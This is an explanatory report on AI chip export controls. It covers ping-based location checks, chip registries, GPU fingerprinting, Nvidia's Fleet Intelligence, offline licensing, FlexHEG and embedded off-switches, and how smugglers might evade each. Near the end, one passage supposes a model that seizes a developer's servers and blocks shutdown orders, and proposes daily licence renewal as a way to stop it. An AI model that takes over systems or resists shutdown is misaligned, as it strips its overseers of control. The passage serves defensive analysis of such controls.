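Waiting to activate SL5 is risky because a developer has to recognise the right moment about six months ahead, and activation does not recover models already stolen. SL5 also protects model weights better than research insights. A rival with enough chips could use stolen insights to train its own model, and RAND found 44 ways to steal them.

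## Can a chip's location be checked from afar?

An attestation report does not show where a chip is, so checking its location from a distance requires a separate test. In *V-PEA*, a draft internet standard, Krishnan (2026) points out that neither proof of sound software nor proof of location is enough alone, because a genuine machine may be in the wrong country and a compromised one may report a false location. The US government wants both kinds of proof because smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chips into China.

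GPS is a poor way to check a chip's location because buildings can block satellite signals and an owner can feed the receiver a false signal with equipment costing about $200, according to IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A chip could instead use signals from nearby mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi routers, but it would need an antenna, and those signals are also easy to fake. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can track a shipment in transit, but the buyer can throw them away after unpacking the servers.

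IAPS favoured a different method, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Researchers call this ping-based location verification.

### Timing a signed reply

The check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It works like this:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
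3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The owner could not have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody knew the number.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion is:

d ≤ vt/2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, v is the fastest speed the signal could have travelled, and t is the round-trip time. Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways.

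If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light covers 300,000 km a second and the signal has to travel both ways. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the limit at light speed.

Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. Even at the speed of light, a message from Singapore to Hainan and back would take more than 13 milliseconds. If a server in Singapore receives a valid signed reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in China, though it might be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Hanoi is much harder because it is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need the reply within one millisecond to rule out China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),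 a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify a country but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. This suits export enforcement, because a smuggler with a GPU in Shenzhen needs it to look close to Singapore. But internet traffic also gets congested and often takes a roundabout route, so an honest owner's chip can look farther away too. If the reply from a GPU in Singapore takes 30 milliseconds, the timing shows only that the GPU is within 4,500 km, a range that includes much of China, so it can't confirm that the GPU is outside China.

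The server can reduce these false alarms by repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply. Every valid reply sets a true upper limit on the chip's distance, so one quick reply among a hundred slow ones is enough. If every reply is slow, the owner may have a poor connection or may be delaying the replies deliberately. Deliberate delays leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and this may attract an investigator's attention.

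Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one, which can only place it somewhere inside a circle. If two servers 1,800 km apart each find that a chip is within 1,000 km, it must be where the two circles overlap, an area about 200 km across and 870 km long. IAPS put the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on how they combine the measurements and where the servers are.

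IAPS considered it much easier to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country than to find a chip that could be anywhere. The easier check may need only one nearby server and a quick reply from the chip. IAPS thought it was worth adding to chips as soon as possible and would probably need no new hardware.

### Keeping track of the chips

The server also needs a list of which chips to ping and where they should be. IAPS therefore recommended combining the pings with a central chip registry, which would record each chip's identity, its buyer and where the buyer plans to use it. Mobile networks already do something similar. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

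A registry also lets investigators notice chips that never reply and look at all the chips that went to the same buyer or through the same shipping company. A single GPU that stops replying has probably broken down, but if two thousand GPUs from one buyer stop in the same week, investigators have a good reason to visit. A sudden, lasting change in reply times may mean that someone has moved the chips, although a new internet connection could also cause it.

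Keeping the registry accurate would take work. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, explains that a chip may pass through several sellers before it reaches its user. If each seller has to report only its own sales, a chip can disappear from the record at any handover. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export rules. To avoid conflicts of interest, the report recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

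### Decoys, silence and relays

The server can confirm only that a device with the chip's key replied in time. An owner who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the pings and send the GPU to China. If each GPU has its own key, the owner has to extract every key separately, so moving thousands of GPUs this way would be a large project unless the owner found a quick extraction method that worked on all of them.

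Smugglers can evade a location check much more easily by unplugging the chip from the internet. A cluster can train a model using only its internal links, so they lose little by staying offline. IAPS would treat a chip's failure to respond as a warning sign, but investigators would have only the name of its last known owner, not its present location. By the time they arrive, the chips may be in another country.

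Some honest owners also keep their machines offline. The SL5 draft standard, for example, would place a developer's most valuable models on a network with no internet connection. The operator would have to either allow the pings through, which would weaken the isolation, or accept another kind of check. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports mandatory location checks, suggests on-site audits for such data centres.

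An owner could also put a relay in Singapore that forwards each challenge to the GPU in China and returns the GPU's genuine signature to the server. The owner wouldn't need to extract the key, but the extra distance adds a delay that no equipment can eliminate, so the relay would fail if the server required a reply within 5 milliseconds.

Relays become more dangerous when the server allows for the slowness of the ordinary internet. Suppose replies from computers 500 km away usually take 10 milliseconds because the traffic takes a winding route. A server that relies on typical reply times will treat a 10-millisecond reply as coming from about 500 km away, but a smuggler with a straight private fibre could get the same time from a chip 1,000 km away. IAPS warned about such private lines. The verifier can avoid this mistake by calculating every distance limit from the speed of light, but this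 makes the circles larger, so the system needs more servers close to the chips.

IAPS concluded that pings combined with a registry would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most groups other than states. This seems plausible for relays and stolen keys, which take money and skill. It is less convincing for unplugged chips, since anyone can unplug a chip, and the system then helps only if somebody investigates why the chip stopped responding.

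### Identifying a GPU without a stored key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to remove the danger of stolen keys by identifying each GPU from its manufacturing differences. The approach resembles the physically unclonable functions described earlier, but it needs only software, so it could work on existing GPUs.

Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. It repeats the race over many rounds and records the order in which the units reach the counter. The order differs between GPUs, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which part of each unit joins a round and how long that part waits before starting. Changing the seed changes the fingerprint.

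Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. To check the GPU later, a server would send it an unused seed, time the reply, and compare the fingerprint with the stored one. The owner could not reuse an earlier answer and would have no key to copy to a decoy computer.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. Using a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they were right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

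These are good results for a first attempt, but a real system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and the more GPUs there are, the more likely it is that two will look alike. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a GPU keeps its fingerprint as it ages, or after shipping, a restart or a change in operating temperature.

The program's running time is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the calculation to hide a greater distance, for instance by running the GPU faster than its normal speed. Making it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km of optical fibre each way. The server could not solve this by asking for a quick signature to measure distance and a slow fingerprint to confirm identity, because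 a nearby decoy could supply the signature while the real GPU supplied the fingerprint from China.

A manufacturer that wanted to check each GPU once a week for five years would need 260 seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording the fingerprints would take about 1.7 hours for every GPU before it leaves the factory. That is practical for a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, but solving the timing problem would require a much faster program or one whose running time an owner cannot shorten.

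Owners might also learn to simulate a GPU well enough to calculate its fingerprint without having the GPU itself. Tee and Happel suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has defeated the known ones can't be sure of passing the next check. The manufacturer would have to run all of them before selling the GPU, since it could not trust an uncooperative owner to record the fingerprints afterwards.

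### Pings or inspectors?

A government can also send someone to check a chip's location in person. Chip companies used to track shipments by having employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this method as expensive and open to abuse.

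CSET compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and methods that locate a chip electronically, including GPS and pings. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

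| Method | Accuracy | Main weakness | Met CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 to 100 metres | An owner can fake the signal cheaply | No |
| Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi | About 50 to 500 metres in cities | Insecure signals; needs an antenna | No |
| Signed pings | About 10 to 1,000 km | Cannot locate a chip that is offline | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Exact on the day of the visit | The owner can move the chip afterwards | Yes |

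The most precise electronic methods are therefore also the easiest for a chip's owner to spoof. GPS is a good choice for finding a lost delivery van, but an export official has to assume that the chip's holder may be lying.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what pings and inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. One likely reason is that every inspection needs another visit, while the same servers can ping an extra thousand chips at little cost. CSET expects the advantage of pings to grow as companies install more chips.

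The range of conditions the scenarios cover matters more than their number, because a simulation can't show what would happen if smugglers behaved in ways its designers hadn't considered. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known cases might be half of all smuggling or only a small part of it. CSET's result is good evidence that pings are the cheaper way to look for missing chips, but not that they would find most of them. CSET also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would prevent.

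CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, or less than $10 per chip if spread over 100,000 chips. Their views may differ partly because IAPS was pricing a fairly simple addition to existing chips, while CSET recommends a system with a body that keeps track of every chip and inspectors who investigate leads. Even if the pings cost very little, the government still has to pay people to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

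BIS has few inspectors, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls its resources extremely constrained. An inspector who chooses a data centre at random may spend a week confirming that an honest company has all its GPUs. Pings could direct that inspector to a site where hundreds of GPUs have stopped responding. Inspectors, in turn, can examine chips that are offline and notice when a decoy is answering pings for a missing GPU.

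The owner should not know far in advance when inspectors are coming. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version of that pending US bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, because it allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the Malaysian smuggling case described earlier supports the argument, since the chips left for China only after inspectors had seen them. An unannounced second visit or regular pings might have revealed that they were gone.

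CSET recommends letting companies start with any method that meets its four criteria, so they can develop and test competing systems before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. This would avoid committing everyone to an untested design, but it would also give smugglers time to look for the company with the weakest checks.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology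 Review Reports* (2026).

Nvidia already had a tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, which it had announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor GPUs in several data centres. The software is free and open source. It shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the machines' health and uses cryptography to check the GPUs' integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It judges whether chips are where they should be by combining operating data from the servers with the time that messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

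On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the tool's records to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg described the measures as a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

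Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, so location checks are practical for many willing customers. That is probably no more than a few per cent of the world's AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which GPUs it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse.

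An uncooperative owner could get around Fleet Intelligence in several ways. It depends on software running on the customer's servers, where the customer controls the operating system and the network connection. It supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the older H100 can also sign reports about itself. If the tool has to accept unsigned data from an older GPU, the owner may be able to send it false data. On the newer GPUs, the owner would need to steal keys, fake the timing or disconnect the machines.

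Nvidia's main leverage is that most neoclouds will want to buy more GPUs, including the next generation, which gives them a strong reason to keep the tool running. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped it get approval for GPUs. But Nvidia has no such leverage over a shell company that smugglers set up for a single purchase.

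Even so, Fleet Intelligence would have made the Malaysian scheme harder if the buyer had been required to use it. The smugglers needed to satisfy the inspectors only once. With continuous reporting, they would have had to make 2,400 chips appear to be in Malaysia long after the real ones had left. If the chips had stopped reporting, investigators would have known roughly when they disappeared and whom to question. This assumes that Nvidia would have noticed and promptly told BIS, and that BIS would have sent someone. Nvidia has not said whether it will share the data with BIS outside audits. It also earns money from the customers it would be reporting to BIS. CSET wants an independent body to run the servers to avoid this kind of conflict.

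An owner could also leave the GPUs where the export licence allows and rent them over the internet to someone in China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases.

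## Can a chip enforce limits on its own use?

A location check can show that a GPU has gone missing, but it can't stop anyone from using the chip. Researchers have therefore proposed chips that slow down or stop when their owner breaks the rules. Such chips would rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, a general term for security or policy functions built into AI chips or attached to them.

Under most of the proposals, a chip would stop working unless someone kept renewing its permission to run. The permission has to be renewed because simply ordering a chip to stop would not work against a hostile owner, who could unplug the network cable before the order arrived.

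### Licences that run out

In offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which is a small signed file. The owner can deliver the file on a storage drive, so the chip needs no internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into three parts:

- **The licence** allows one chip to do a set amount of work. It contains that chip's ID number, so the owner can't use it on another chip, and a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice.
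- **The meter** counts the work.
- **The throttle** slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

The chip checks the signature on each licence with a public key held in memory that nobody can change. To cheat, an owner would have to steal the matching private key, falsify the meter or disable the throttle.

According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's version drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that could train a model of GPT-4's size in a month would then need about eight years. The throttled cluster could still do as much arithmetic as 200 ordinary H100s, so the limit would hamper large training runs much more than modest uses.

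Intel's On Demand programme already does something similar by requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain features of a processor. But a smuggler who can't get a licence has a stronger reason to attack the chip than a company that can pay for one.

AI chips might not need new hardware to enforce basic limits on their use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had three common features: a check on firmware signatures, a block on reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. The H100 appears to have all three. Without the block on old firmware, an owner could go back to a version that has no licence check. Petrie acknowledges that the design would remain vulnerable to physical attack, so it would be least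 reliable against the buyers export officials worry about most.

### Counting operations and limiting links

A meter could measure arithmetic operations, data sent to memory, electricity use or clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a processor's work). Petrie favours clock cycles because they are easy to count, fairly hard to falsify and roughly proportional to the operations in a training run. But a cycle count can't be used to tell AI from other work, so a weather simulation would use up a licence as fast as training would.

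H100s already count their floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but also the weakest, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Even an accurate meter on one chip reveals little about a large training run. GPT-4's training, spread over 20,000 chips, comes to about 10²¹ operations per chip. An H100 working at the same rate for a month would reach that total on any task, including answering customers' questions. A regulator who wanted to limit only large training runs would need to combine counts from many chips or limit how many chips can work together.

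O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit the links between chips. A manufacturer could join chips into a fixed group, or pod, whose members exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside. Or each chip could check its neighbours' identities and connect to no more than a permitted number of them, which a regulator could raise or lower. Fixed pods are hard to maintain because chips in large clusters often fail and technicians have to replace them. An adjustable limit avoids this problem, but an owner might forge an instruction to raise it.

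Encryption could enforce either limit. If chips encrypt everything they send one another, a regulator can control the size of a cluster by deciding which chips receive the keys. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt their fast links, so some of the necessary hardware exists.

An owner may need to compromise only a few chips to get around link limits and join several pods into a large cluster, because those chips can then pass training updates between pods. Licences don't have this weakness, since an owner who wants to use 20,000 unlicensed chips at full speed has to defeat the licence check on every one.

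The owner might also manage a large training run over slow links, though it would take longer. Ansari reports that one proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comments, would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved pod. If a whole pod shared that limit, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, would take about 33 minutes. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, so the limit would slow it severely. But the developers of INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, trained it with exchanges only every 38 minutes.

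### A sealed processor that applies rules

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would use a second processor to control the AI chip. David Dalrymple had the original idea, which Petrie and colleagues developed in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A sealed case would hold the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that handles everything entering or leaving the chip. As in a bank's hardware security module, sensors would erase the secret keys if someone opened the case. They could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set them off remotely.

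The guarantee processor could apply more complicated rules than a licence meter can. Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until it has passed a safety test. Each guarantee processor would attach to its results a signed record of how many operations had gone into them. The next processor would add its own operations to the total. When the total reached 10²⁶, the processors would stop unless they had a valid test result.

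The same hardware could prevent a model from running without its safeguards. Only approved FlexHEG devices could decrypt the weights, and they would run the model only with its monitor switched on. Developers can already use a similar key-release scheme on rented servers, but the important difference is that FlexHEG hardware is supposed to withstand tampering by its owner.

A rule can cover only what the processor can detect. A model that searches a computer system for security flaws does the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. A developer could evade a size limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them later. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than one large model, and suggest setting the limit lower to compensate. According to Ansari, nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if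 all its traffic passed through a second processor.

In Dalrymple's more ambitious original plan, the devices would have enforced their rules perfectly without reporting to any authority, so governments would not have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this, because some rules are too vague for a chip to check by itself and the sealed case would need occasional inspections to be trusted. Those inspections require a list of owners and locations.

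### Ten thousand small locks

An owner who opens a FlexHEG case without triggering its sensors has defeated the system on that chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, also by Petrie, avoids this single barrier by scattering thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across the chip itself. Each block checks its own licence:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip's owner passes the number to the licensing authority, which signs it if it approves.
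3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

As in attestation, the fresh random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a smuggler who unplugs a chip to move it needs a new licence to start it again.

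Each block also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as directing data left or right. If a block stops, data goes to the wrong place and the chip's calculations come out wrong. An attacker therefore can't just remove the blocks, and has to make each one do its ordinary task without a licence.

The blocks are small because checking a signature takes only about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and with a little more circuitry for the random numbers, each block needs about 40,000 transistors. For a chip with 10,000 blocks:

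10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would take up about 0.5% of the chip. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to defend a block against attacks that disturb its voltage or measure its power use. Power measurement matters less here, because the main design stores no secret that an attacker could learn that way. Even if better defences made every block four times as large, the blocks would take up only about 2% of the chip.

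Attackers usually need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. The blocks reverse this. If an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of disabling all *N* blocks is:

P = *p*ᴺ

An attacker who can defeat each lock 99.9% of the time would defeat all 10,000 locks on only about one chip in 22,000. The attacker may not need to disable quite every lock, but would still have to repeat the work on each chip, and a cluster of 20,000 chips would contain 200 million locks. The tools that laboratories commonly use to edit circuits are also too coarse for advanced chips, and designers could place each lock right beside the circuits it controls, so that an imprecise edit would damage both.

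Putting many blocks on a chip doesn't help if they share a flaw. A stolen signing key would unlock all of them, and so would a mathematical break in the signature method. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use a secret key in place of public-key signatures, and others would use no cryptography at all. In one design without cryptography, a block and the licensing authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. After 100 monthly licences, an attacker might know half the secret and would then need about 33 million guesses to forge the next licence, which would take roughly a year if the block accepted only one guess a second. That is poor protection by ordinary standards, but it would still work if a mathematical discovery broke the blocks that rely on cryptography.

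The licences would also be a burden in a highly secure data centre. A licence of ten thousand 128-bit numbers takes up 160 kilobytes, so 20,000 chips would need 3.2 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take about seven hours over the 1-megabit-per-second link that might protect a developer's weights. Daily renewals would use nearly a third of the link's capacity. Encrypted data looks random, so a thief might also disguise stolen weights as licence requests.

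### How close are these designs to use?

No AI chip on sale enforces limits like these. In April 2026, Ansari placed on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and FlexHEG in a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari ranked link limits built into chips lower, among concepts with no clear route to a product. The ranking relied on published work, so a chipmaker's private prototype would not have counted.

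CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, mostly because they are hard to protect against tampering. Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If firms had started in December 2026, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between 2032 and 2034. In the meantime, companies would keep buying chips without the mechanisms, and a rule that applied only to new chips would leave them unrestricted.

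CNAS therefore recommended proceeding in stages. Chipmakers would begin with firmware licences on exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, then make the chips tamper-evident, and only later try to make them tamper-proof. This would provide some protection early and let engineers learn from failures. Governments would have to avoid relying on the early versions to withstand a hostile state.

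Chipmakers also need a reason to develop security features. CNAS (2024) later suggested that the US government promise not to place new export restrictions on chips with an approved set of these features. A manufacturer could then recover its costs through sales it might otherwise lose.

### Nvidia's objection

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, alleged that Nvidia's chips contained back doors and summoned the company to explain. The questions concerned the H20, an AI chip that Washington had recently allowed Nvidia to sell to China again (Kicevski, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*, 2025). Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official, repeated the denial in a blog post (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China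 summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

Nvidia's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, appeared on August 5 and was also aimed at American policymakers, some of whom wanted controls built into exported chips. (The pending Chip Security Act disclaims kill switches.) Reber called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that they would create a single point of failure and destroy trust in American technology, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He added that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use Nvidia's GPUs.

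The risk from hackers depends on the design. A thief could use a stolen key to shut down chips that obey signed orders to stop, but could use a stolen licence key only to keep chips running. To stop licensed chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block the delivery of new licences. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days, which would give the authority time to recover. But a chip that restarted during an outage would lose its remaining allowance, and hardware in large clusters fails often enough that some chips would restart every day.

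Reber's objection applies more strongly to FlexHEG. Its guarantee processor handles all of the chip's data and has to accept regular updates, perhaps every three months. Someone who obtained the update keys could install software that copied the data or stopped the chip. Nvidia's customers already face some of this risk, since Nvidia signs the firmware for their GPUs, but today they can refuse an update. A FlexHEG device would stop working if its owner refused updates for too long.

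CNAS says that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors, and that it should mainly cover specialised data-centre chips. That would exempt the GPU in a car or a medical scanner, but not hospital software that runs in the cloud, so a licensing failure could still harm people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

Reber's argument about trust is harder to answer. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over a switch that Nvidia says does not exist, so one that Nvidia admitted to would hardly reassure it. China also wants its own chip industry to succeed, which gives its officials a reason to cast doubt on American chips whatever they contain. Some buyers might still accept a licensed chip if the alternative was no chip, but those with a choice of supplier would have good reason to buy from another.

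Reber contrasted a built-in switch with optional software that the user controls. That contrast became less clear in November 2026, when Nvidia announced that overseas neoclouds would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. But Nvidia presents the tool as a way to monitor GPUs, which gives a supplier much less power over a customer's chips than being able to turn them off.

### Who should hold the key?

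Export controls let the United States block further chip sales to another country. If it also controlled the licences, it could stop the chips that the country had already bought, including those running its banks and public services. It could do this by refusing to sign new licences, without attacking anything or sending anyone abroad. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, however well the engineering works. The IAEA's nuclear inspections offer little precedent, since the agency works with the consent of its members and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

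Supporters have proposed publishing the designs so that every buyer can check them for back doors. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) promised a fully open source and auditable system. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge that a published design can hide a weakness, and note long-standing suspicions that the NSA did this with two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the system together and justify every choice to one another. If the states couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

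These measures would make a secret back door much harder to include. But they wouldn't stop the licence-holder from openly refusing to renew, which is the main fear of a country that imports chips. If two processors have to agree for the chip to run, either side's processor could also stop it.

Another proposal is to require signatures from several governments. How much this helps depends on the number. Suppose five governments each hold a key:

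| Signatures a chip needs | Refusals that would stop it | Governments that could keep it running against the others' wishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, so strengthening protection against one abuse weakens protection against the other. If a single signature is enough, no government can disable another's chips, but any government can license whatever it likes. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's computing by refusing.

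Aarne and Petrie would require every major power to approve a change in the rules, but let a majority extend the existing ones. A government that rejected a new rule could then block it without stopping anyone's chips. This is a sensible compromise, but a majority could still act against one country. Some governments might also publicly agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for their own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest numbering every approval in sequence so that no two could conflict, but they leave the details to future research.

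Requiring several parties to approve a training run with cryptographic keys would be more useful for a treaty than for export controls. Governments that sign a treaty can bargain for a key, but a government that restricts exports has little reason to give one to its customers. Ansari found no prototype of such a system and rates the idea as speculative.

A device could also guarantee some minimum use whatever happens to its licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters, along with models that governments have approved as safe. Cutting off a country's licences would then stop its largest training runs, but its hospitals and banks could keep using their approved models. This would remove much of the danger, but it is technically difficult. The guarantee is worth little if a later update can withdraw it, but preventing such updates would also prevent engineers from repairing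 loopholes in it.

Among proposals for such chips, those that only report on their use, without enforcing limits, best answer the sovereignty objection, because no government could disable another's chips. Governments would learn whether others were keeping an agreement and respond to violations politically. Aarne and Petrie also think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules, because a country that discovered cheating could stop complying immediately. Built-in rules would keep restraining honest countries even after a cheat had found a way around them.

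But reports deter only those who fear the consequences. A smuggled GPU that stops reporting still works at full speed, and a terrorist group would not mind being caught breaking an agreement. Chips that only report would suit an agreement between states that both want it to last, but they would add little to export enforcement, where investigators already have trouble following up on chips that stop reporting.

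Much of the dispute would not arise if the chip's owner held the key. Petrie and colleagues would let the owner set a FlexHEG device's rules, and an AI developer could use a licence in the same way to keep control of its own models. Suppose the developer's staff kept the signing key on a separate machine and renewed the cluster's licences every day. If a model took over the servers and blocked every order to shut down, the staff could refuse to sign new licences, and its chips would slow down or stop within a day. The developer would have no reason to attack its own chips, so Petrie's firmware version might be enough, provided that the model couldn't alter the firmware or trick someone into signing.

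## Can outsiders verify what a cluster is computing?

No chip on sale can enforce a treaty, so governments that agreed to limit AI training would have to check on one another. Each would want proof that the others were keeping to the limit, but none would want to reveal its model weights, training data or code. Companies have a milder version of the same problem with domestic regulators.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into two parts. The first is to check that the work declared by a cluster's owner happened as described. The second is to make sure that there is no undeclared work, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or at a hidden site.

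Undeclared work is hard to rule out because one training run can take up a small share of a data centre's computing time. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year. Training a model of GPT-4's size would take about 14 million, or 1.6% of that. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the verifier has to account for more than 98% of the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting".

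### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that they reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. These sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

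The 10-megawatt figure comes from that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But small sites matter because a thousand H100s could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 19 months.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock.

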